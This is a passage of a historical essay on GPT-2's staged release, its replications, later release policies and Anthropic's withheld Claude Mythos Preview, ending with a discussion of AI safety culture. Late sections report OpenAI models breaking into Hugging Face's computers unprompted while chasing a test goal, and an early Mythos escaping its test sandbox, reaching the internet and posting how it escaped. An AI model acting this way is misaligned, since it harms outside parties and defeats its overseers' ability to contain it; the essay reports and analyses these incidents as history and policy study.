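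Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because adversaries would eventually build better generators and researchers who had never studied one would have no defense. Cohen made the same case to MIT Technology Review, saying that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. This is a good argument for giving the model to people who build detectors, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a copy. OpenAI's own best detector used another company's language model, so detecting a generator's text did not always require its weights. Publishing a model also lets forgers train it further until detectors miss its text, as the Middlebury researchers had shown.

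Other researchers had told Zellers they found such models dangerous, so he compromised and at first gave the largest Grover only to people who asked by email. He vetted them mostly by searching for their names on Google.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it during a vacation and had never used the necessary hardware before. He estimated that the computing was worth $43,000, but Google had provided it free. He said OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". He admitted that OpenAI's secrecy had attracted him, saying "It was much cooler to do something scary". He also distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed.

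Jack Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 spoke to Leahy by video the day after he wrote to them. Clark described how people might misuse the model, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away better informed but still inclined to publish. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded and Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it mattered whether AI researchers made a norm of respecting a colleague who wanted to take time over a dangerous system, because somebody might one day build a superintelligent one. Leahy agreed at once, and did not want to become famous for breaking that norm.

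So Leahy did not release his copy of GPT-2 because of the old fear of extinction, after the warning about fake news had failed to persuade him. A less flattering explanation is that his copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so he had little to lose by withholding it. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) acknowledged the weakness but wrote that it did not affect his main arguments. He thought the model might still help somebody build a better one, and that publishing it would undermine his message either way.

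Gokaslan and Cohen, computer science graduate students at Brown University, did publish theirs, putting a 1.5-billion-parameter model online on 22 August under a title that said they had replicated GPT-2 "because you can too". By standard measures, it was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the half-sized version OpenAI had released that week. Their reasons were much like Zellers's. In *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Cohen told Analytics India Magazine that publishing would let everyone discuss security and help researchers guard against future abuse. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's barrier was too low to keep out an attacker.

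Their project used $500,000 worth of computing, a figure they first published and then removed as misleading. That amount covered ten models, and the best was the first one they trained, so one model cost about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate in February. Gokaslan thought a careful builder could train one for under $10,000 by waiting more than a month. Like Leahy, they paid nothing, because Google supplied the computing.

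Google had a commercial reason to give away computing power. It was competing with Nvidia to supply the hardware for large models, and people who had written code for its chips would return as customers. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the two students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about giving away dangerous computing power. Nvidia published the code for training Megatron, which was more than five times the size of GPT-2, but did not release the model itself. OpenAI's warning had therefore made both companies nervous about press coverage, but they still wanted to sell the hardware for training such models.

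In September, Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, ending whatever control OpenAI still had over access to such models. Users could specify the style of CTRL's text, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Salesforce's researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI before publishing, but not OpenAI. They asked people not to use CTRL for purposes such as promoting violence, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

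Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face, a start-up known for sharing its work, trained its own version of GPT-2 and said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Shevlane suggests that companies cooperated more readily than universities because companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers, who worry about scandals.

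### What the delay achieved

Shevlane estimates that the delay kept a model comparable to the full GPT-2 out of a malicious user's reach for four to seven months. Gokaslan and Cohen published their model 189 days (a little over six months) after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withheld its full model for another 75 days, during which anybody could download one nearly as good. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models was one reason for the final release.

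In its 2019 report, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. This does not show that the delay worked, because the result would have been the same if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Suppose someone thought in February 2019 that there was a 20 per cent chance of serious misuse if everyone could download GPT-2. If the only possibilities are that the delay prevented misuse or that GPT-2 was harmless, there would be no misuse in either case, so its absence should leave the estimate at 20 per cent.

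The period after November 2019 is a better test, because the full model was then available to everyone. If a dangerous GPT-2 would have had a 70 per cent chance of causing visible trouble before better models replaced it, and no such trouble appeared, the chance that it was dangerous falls from 20 per cent to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a competent government might have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing. But if the delay had been stopping many forgers, some of them should have appeared when it ended.

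Five years later, Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, "but it mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The harm had so far been less severe than he had expected, and "the internet still has integrity". The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the web with poor-quality text to make money, with no particular wish to deceive anybody.

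Clark blamed the error on how he and his colleagues had imagined misuse. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Abuse became common only when companies offered AI through simple websites that anyone could use. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had listed misuses such as impersonation without testing them. The survey of fake news stories was an exception, and he thought it had given the discussion some factual basis. OpenAI had a similar experience with its later models, and admitted that it took longer to deal with some kinds of abuse because it had no clear policy on them.

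The delay may also have provoked people into copying GPT-2. Clark suspected that fewer people would have made copies if OpenAI had released the model immediately, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's remark about doing something scary supports him. But fewer copies would not have meant less access, since OpenAI's own model would have been available from the first day. The provocation probably hurt OpenAI's standing with other researchers more than it weakened the delay.

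Clark's last objection was that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He took an estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and calculated that the same job would cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at around $20. On Clark's figures, the cost halved about every eight months. This is a strong argument against keeping a model secret for good, but a much weaker one against a nine-month pause, in which the cost would have fallen by a little more than half.

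Clark's mistake made him more sceptical of licences for AI developers and other strict rules based on predictions of future harm. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how people use them. His essay is unusually frank about his errors, though by 2024 he was also a senior figure at a company that would have to follow such strict rules.

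Even so, the decision in February 2019 was not foolish. OpenAI did not know how people would use a program like GPT-2, and delaying its release for a few months had fairly little disadvantage. OpenAI could end the delay at any time, but it could never have recalled the weights after releasing them. The delay probably prevented very little, because unskilled forgers had no easy way to use GPT-2 and skilled ones did not need OpenAI's permission. It gave researchers time to work on detectors, though nobody had to rely on them to deal with large amounts of GPT-2 text.

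Cameron defended the decision, saying OpenAI had to start changing the field's habits "when it will seem like a big joke", or it would not be ready when those habits mattered. Leahy's change of mind and the cooperation of several companies show that the example had some effect within months. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI also hosted a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. They did not agree, but one guest, who had recently designed a large laboratory's review process, left intending to look into adding the check.

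Practising on a program that turned out to be fairly harmless also made later warnings easier to laugh at. When the Slate article reappeared on Hacker News in 2026, one reader proposed a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments" and listed "GPT-2 too dangerous" first.

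## What did later model releases take from GPT-2?

OpenAI ended its GPT-2 experiment in November 2019 by publishing the full model. It has never published the weights of the next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020, it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' programs send text over the internet to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation.

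This idea predated GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues had suggested such access in their 2018 report on malicious use, and software companies had sold services this way for years. But OpenAI drew on its experience with GPT-2 when it explained the choice.

### Money, size and misuse

In answers to common questions about the API, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that models of this size were too expensive for most people to run. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes. A leading graphics processor of 2020 held 40 gigabytes, so a user would have needed at least nine. GPT-2's weights take up about 3 gigabytes and fit on a gaming computer.

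OpenAI said misuse had been a key concern with GPT-2 and was "difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced". In 2019 it had released increasingly large versions of GPT-2, none of which it could take back. With GPT-3, it gradually widened access to a model it could switch off. It started with a small test group and reviewed each customer's product before launch, asking how open-ended the product was, who would use it and what the customer would do about misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or astroturfing.

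Both money and safety were reasons to withhold the weights, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. TechTalks saw "clear signs" that OpenAI was becoming a product company, at least in part. Microsoft had just built OpenAI a supercomputer, and that September it licensed GPT-3 for its own products. But OpenAI kept a waiting list for the API until November 2021, which must have cost it sales. OpenAI said that progress on safeguards had made it possible to end the list, though a company short of computing power might have kept one anyway. OpenAI would probably have withheld the weights for commercial reasons even if nobody had worried about GPT-2. The GPT-2 episode explains the rules about who could use the model and for what better than it explains the decision to withhold the weights.

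OpenAI (2024) gave a simpler account four years later, in a comment to a US government agency considering policy on open weights. It quoted its reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about size. It also said that it had released the full GPT-2 after seeing no significant misuse, without mentioning that other groups had already published similar models.

Through the API, OpenAI could see what people did with a language model. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Because propagandists had traditionally written long articles, OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output. A trial showed that these limits had little effect on how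 often people broke its rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. Zelikman had argued in 2019 that short comments were the main concern.

Some people who worried about AI safety thought the weights should be public. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and argued that publishing the model would do more good than harm because it would allow more safety research. Rowan Zellers had made a similar argument about Grover. The argument is strongest for research that requires looking inside a model, which an API does not allow.

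### A scale of release options

By 2023 developers were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman proposed a scale with six levels. She had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and by then worked at Hugging Face.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|--|--|--|
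| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get the system in steps over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use it through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs to it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the weights on their own computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data and other parts | BLOOM |

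As systems become more open, outsiders can study them more easily, but developers find it harder to prevent misuse. Closed systems leave power with the few companies rich enough to build them. Solaiman treated who gets access as a separate choice from how open the system is, so a developer can offer an API to everyone or only to people it has approved.

Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other five levels describe what people can do with a system at a given moment. Solaiman classified each system by its original release and noted that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable.

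She looked at systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had mostly been open until GPT-2, after which closed and limited releases became more common. The change may also have had other causes, since language models became valuable and expensive in the same period and more large companies began to build them. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end of the scale. OpenAI's example may have made secrecy more respectable, but Google and DeepMind also had ordinary business reasons for it.

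Other people tried to move some of these decisions away from the developers. The Partnership on AI, whose dinner in March 2019 had ended without agreement, later ran a project on publication norms. It recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, and that laboratories and conferences consider those harms before publication. A group at Stanford called for shared norms on releasing large general-purpose models, with a board to review access. Such a board would have fixed a weakness in the GPT-2 partnerships, in which OpenAI chose who could study its model and could block their papers on safety grounds. But companies could ignore both proposals. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that there was still no standards body for release, nor any organisation that routinely brought developers together to discuss it. She also cited a survey in which language researchers were about evenly split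 on whether developers should be responsible for the misuse of systems they had made public.

### Leaks

A staged release works only if nobody leaks the later stages before the developer is ready. In August 2022 Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on a hosted service before it published the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had meant to publish them anyway, so the leak mostly just left it less time to look for problems. Early in 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

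OpenAI warned in 2019 that every extra partner made a leak more likely. Solaiman agreed that approving each user is an unreliable way to control a downloadable model, because researchers share things with colleagues. She thought it was still some barrier, though. An API avoids this problem because customers never receive the weights.

### Testing instead of withholding

According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, staged release did not catch on, and companies instead made models safer before releasing them. They hired people to try to provoke harmful behaviour before launch, a practice called red teaming. They trained models to refuse dangerous requests and published system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, faults and safety tests. They also limited how people could use their services. OpenAI, for example, capped the number of requests a customer could make, which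 slowed spammers.

OpenAI continued to release models gradually, starting with small groups of users and letting in more as it learned, a practice it called iterative deployment. But its reasoning had changed since 2019, when it delayed GPT-2 so that people could study the model before it spread. By 2024 OpenAI argued that a laboratory can learn only so much on its own, so a developer has to put systems into use to find out how people will abuse them.

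OpenAI's best example was an operation with Microsoft against hackers working for foreign governments, who had been using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could detect the hackers and cut them off because they were using its service. If it had published the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument to an agency that was considering rules for OpenAI's competitors, but the point about detection is correct.

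Learning from how people use a model makes sense only as long as the first mistakes are small, so it is a poor way to find out whether the model can help someone cause a disaster. OpenAI accepted this in its Preparedness Framework, which rated models on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Under the version it described in 2024, OpenAI would not release a model rated High or Critical until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. If a model posed a severe risk, OpenAI suggested giving people who run essential services early access so that they could strengthen their defences. It compared this to the computer security practice of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it, a practice Brundage and colleagues had discussed in 2018.

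### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did something very similar two years later. On 7 April 2026 it announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explained that the main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. That skill is as useful for breaking into a program as for repairing it.

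Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who would get access instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software would do the same. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first and eventually offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone.

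Claude Mythos was unusual because Anthropic ordinarily sold its best models and gave danger as its main reason for not selling this one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, wrongly called it the first model other than GPT-2 that the public initially could not use at all. OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 the day it announced the model, and Google and DeepMind had since announced systems that they kept closed, such as Imagen and Gopher.

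Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for dangerous models, had not required it to hold Mythos back. It had assessed Mythos under that policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. thezvi found it alarming that the policy had missed the danger that worried Anthropic most, though he was somewhat reassured that the company had held the model back anyway.

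### Mythos compared with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|--|--|--|
| Harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam | Attacks on computers through unknown flaws |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of writing | Specific flaws, some already repaired, and test results |
| First access | Smallest model for everyone; full model for a few journalists, then research partners | About 50 organisations, for security work only |
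| When others caught up | A similar model was public after six months | Anthropic expected it would "not be long" |

Both companies feared misuse, but a delay helps more against the kind Anthropic had in mind, because software companies can use the time to repair the flaws. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. But somebody still has to write a repair for each flaw and install it on every affected machine.

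The evidence was also much stronger. In 2019 OpenAI listed ways to misuse GPT-2 but had tested none of them. Anthropic named specific flaws that Mythos had found. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The programs' maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so the claims did not rest on Anthropic's word alone. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

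Most of the evidence was still secret, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many of these flaws, Anthropic published a hash of its written description, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by April, but not that the flaw was serious.

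Sceptics questioned how much the results meant. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus pointed out that Anthropic had made the task easier by turning off sandboxing, a barrier that confines hostile code. He also said models with public weights could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, though in a simplified setting. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes Yann LeCun calling the affair "BS from self-delusion". It also reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, found the announcement vague and lacking the measurements needed to check it. Outside researchers had complained in 2019 that they could not examine the full GPT-2. The same problem returned with Mythos, which Marcus admitted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying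 new report on Mythos?* he had not been able to try.

thezvi was willing to take Anthropic's word, partly because large technology companies had joined the project. LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*, an article in a Greek magazine, noted that one of them was Google, a direct competitor. Their participation shows that they thought Mythos worth trying on their own software. It is weaker evidence that a public release would have been a catastrophe, since a company with a lot of code to protect would accept a good free tool in any case. LiFO also pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain. Once the free use ran out, it planned to charge partners five times the price of Opus.

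Anthropic soon offered something comparable. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the best publicly available model. The current versions are Fable 5.1, for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, for approved organisations. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to an older model. On 6 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI could not have controlled GPT-2 this way after releasing its weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

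In July, about three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face while being tested on their hacking skills. Hugging Face hosts many of the world's public AI models. The break-in shows that Anthropic was not alone in having a model that could attack a real company. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's models were as good as Mythos, since nobody had set both the same task.

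### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI explained the attack by saying that the models were trying to solve a test called ExploitGym and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. OpenAI published its early findings to help defenders understand the attack and judge what such models could now do.

OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-2 to do harm. This time its models attacked a company without anyone telling them to, which is much closer to the loss of control that Legg and Bostrom warned about.

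Keeping such a model from the public only partly solves the problem, because the laboratory still runs it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic had seen a milder version of the problem with Mythos. According to The Decoder, an early version of Mythos got out of a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it got out on public websites. Anthropic had been worried enough to spend 24 hours checking Mythos before letting most of its staff use it, which it had never done with an earlier model. GPT-2 did not pose this problem because it could only produce text, not act on a computer.

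### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

Critics of these later warnings often bring up GPT-2. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that the Hugging Face incident was mainly a public-relations story, part of a "messaging campaign that began with the announcement of GPT-2 in 2019". He argued that when OpenAI calls its technology dangerous, it is also telling people that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators. The alarm over GPT-2 has also spread to other models. ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* applied GPT-2's "too dangerous" label to GPT-3 and linked GPT-3 to the same fears of convincing fake news.

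Thickstun is right that such warnings are good advertising, which is a reason not to trust them without other evidence. OpenAI may have presented the story to its own advantage, but Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

Some of the same people were involved in withholding both GPT-2 and Mythos. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time of the first decision and ran Anthropic at the time of the second, and Jack Clark had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. They had overestimated how soon people would misuse a language model, so it was fair to ask whether they were doing so again with Mythos.

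One false alarm does not show that their judgement was bad, though. Suppose that delaying a model for a few months does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous one does 50, and a laboratory delays every model with a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous. It will be wrong 24 times out of 25, but each delay will prevent an expected 0.04 × 50 = 2 units of harm, twice what it causes. This calculation omits the harm done if people who have heard many false alarms ignore the next one, as they may. That harm is greater when the public needs to act on the warning. For Mythos, Anthropic needed to convince only the companies that had software to repair.

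The more direct reply is that the evidence in 2026 was of a different kind. thezvi agreed that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless, but said that the case for restricting Mythos was not "about an amorphous fear". The Decoder made the same contrast. OpenBSD's maintainers could check their code to see whether it had a 27-year-old flaw, and GPT-2's record has no bearing on what they would find. That record is still relevant to claims that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's prediction that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

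Some people who had been sceptical of the larger warnings also took the new evidence seriously. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI should be understood much like earlier technologies. In September, its article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* explained how recent events had changed its writers' views on safety. They agreed with security experts that OpenAI had taken too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they thought companies would need to invest in better methods for more capable systems.

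The older argument about extinction remains unsettled. Thousands of software flaws are good evidence that criminals could do great damage with a model like Mythos, but little evidence either way on whether a machine might one day take control from people. Anthropic assessed that danger separately and put the risk from Mythos acting against its makers' intentions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

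## How did the early warnings shape the field's safety culture?

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview even though its written policy did not require it to. No set of rules covers every danger, so safety depends heavily on whether people act on a danger when doing so is expensive and nobody is forcing them. Engineers call the habits, rules and incentives behind such decisions a safety culture. The nuclear industry got the idea from a disaster, whereas AI developers started with warnings, some of which came from the developers themselves.

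### What nuclear engineers and pilots mean by it

Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first used the term "safety culture" in 1986, in their report on the Chernobyl accident. Others took it up without agreeing on what it meant, so the experts defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). An organisation has a safety culture if its people and ways of working ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority. The operator of a nuclear plant should tell all its staff that safety comes before production and project schedules.

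The experts divided responsibility for safety between managers and staff. Managers were to make clear who was responsible for what, provide enough money and experienced people to avoid rushing the work, and set up an internal unit to check on safety and report to senior management. Staff were to ask questions and think about what they were doing instead of following procedures mechanically. Governments were to provide the legal basis for these arrangements and give regulators the power to do their job.

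The experts expected every manager to say, "But this is what we do already", so they asked for tangible evidence. At an AI laboratory, this might be a profitable product that the company delayed for safety, a safety team that got the resources its managers had promised, or a junior employee who stopped a risky experiment.

An airline may never hear about a near miss unless the pilot reports it, and a pilot who expects to lose his job will keep quiet. In what safety researchers call a just culture, the airline punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended this approach to organisations that build AI, and used Boeing as a warning. Boeing's culture had encouraged unsafe designs, even though aviation was famous for its safety culture. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

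*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called safety culture one of the most important human factors in avoiding an AI catastrophe. Its example was the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety.

Managers can't simply install a safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes culture as a "permitting frame", which doesn't prevent accidents by itself but allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety requires it. On this view, extinction warnings could help by making it normal for AI researchers to discuss catastrophe and object to risks, but could not give them the power to stop anything.

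### Recruits and donors

The warnings brought people into AI laboratories. Legg raised the risks of AGI in job interviews at DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), had worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The warnings also attracted people who mainly wanted to build AGI. By February 2023, Yudkowsky had spent most of the previous twenty years trying to make people more careful. That month, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly by getting many people interested in it, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

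In a 2024 article on the epistemic culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied how this community grew and how its members produce and share knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. They also argued that members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas with them. This helps to explain how an argument that few professionals took seriously in 2011 had so many advocates inside the leading laboratories ten years later.

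Self-selection complicates the evidence from safety staff. Suppose 5 per cent of AI researchers strongly fear extinction and are ten times as likely as other researchers to join a safety team. They would make up about 34 per cent of the team (0.5 / 1.45), even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Widespread fear among safety staff is therefore partly a result of who applied. The fear may still be justified, since the same people also see the systems close up.

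Donors' money also moved from research grants to AI laboratories. Musk's $10 million in 2015 went to research grants. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who had been doubtful in a 2011 phone call with Tallinn, joined its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. These funders hoped to influence how a laboratory behaved, but they could do so only by helping it build AI. Their influence did not last long. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, about 32 times as much as that first round.

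### The founding of Anthropic

Seven people signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. Three of them, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, left to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that, while working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group had come to believe that language models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this would not be enough and somebody also had to make them safe. He later denied that the group had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to carry out your own with people you trust. These are a founder's recollections, and they make his company look good, but they fit his earlier work, which included helping to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the GPT-2 paper.

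Anthropic is probably the most important organisation to come out of the early warnings. Its founders' reasoning was close to Legg's in 2008, and it is open to an objection people had already made to OpenAI, that a careful newcomer adds to the race.

Fortune (2024) reported in August that Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu, two more of the seven, had left OpenAI. The last two, Miles Brundage and Alec Radford, had left by the end of the year. People who change jobs take their habits with them, which spreads a safety culture to their new workplaces and weakens it at the old one.

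### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from A.I.", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

Many people from the earlier history signed, including Altman, Sutskever, Hassabis, Legg, Dario Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn. The 2015 open letter had avoided even the word "risk", but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had now signed a statement that used the word "extinction". LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, did not sign this one.

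The statement committed its signatories to less than a letter published two months earlier, which called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. More than a thousand people signed that letter, including Musk. Hinton refused, telling CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. The May statement proposed no measures, so people who wanted to ban AGI and people who wanted a larger research budget could both agree with it. Like Altman's 2015 blog post, it compared extinction with other dangers and gave no probability.

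The main effect of the one-sentence statement signed by famous people was probably to make the subject respectable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, wrote that people who believe AI could end the world often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound" to politicians. He imagined a senior official who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, rising prices and several planned terrorist attacks when a worried young person with a doctorate arrives to say that something like a god will exist in two years and that everyone may die. The statement gave such visitors an easier way to begin, but it did not tell the official what to do. Clark thought that any policy the official chose would seem far too small to the visitor.

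### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a procedure for acting on these fears. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that reached a higher level would need stronger safeguards. If its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards were ready.

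This was close to the IAEA's principle that safety overrides the schedule, and it had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But the safeguards were ready in time, so this did not test the promise to pause.

Anthropic weakened that promise before it had been tested. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month. A serious argument for the change is that, if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, pausing alone hands the lead to less careful people and may leave the world no safer.

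But the leading laboratories are usually close together, which is when they are most tempted to hurry, so a promise that lapses in those conditions will rarely apply. Every other laboratory can reason the same way, and then nobody pauses. A nuclear plant operator could not keep a faulty reactor running on the grounds that a rival would sell the electricity instead. Nor does it have to choose between safety and keeping up with the rival, because a regulator holds both to the same rules. Anthropic made its promise without such a regulator, and the change to that promise shows how hard it is for one company to keep a safety rule that its competitors don't share.

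Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own written framework. At about the same time, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI's framework had therefore influenced an expensive decision, which is the kind of evidence the IAEA's experts asked for. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical.

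### The people who resigned

In 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The press later reported that the team never received it. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In August, Fortune's list of departures added eight more people, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

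Some of those who left could not speak freely. Since at least 2019 OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. Altman then apologised, and OpenAI dropped the requirement. NDTV reports that another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, turned down nearly $1 million rather than sign. OpenAI had dismissed him over an alleged leak, but he said the real reason was a memo warning the board about poor security. That dispute is hard to judge from outside, but the agreements alone were incompatible with a just culture, because they financially penalised criticism from the people who knew most.

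Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that he was leaving partly to write poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". He gave no specific example, so the letter is weak evidence about what Anthropic had done.

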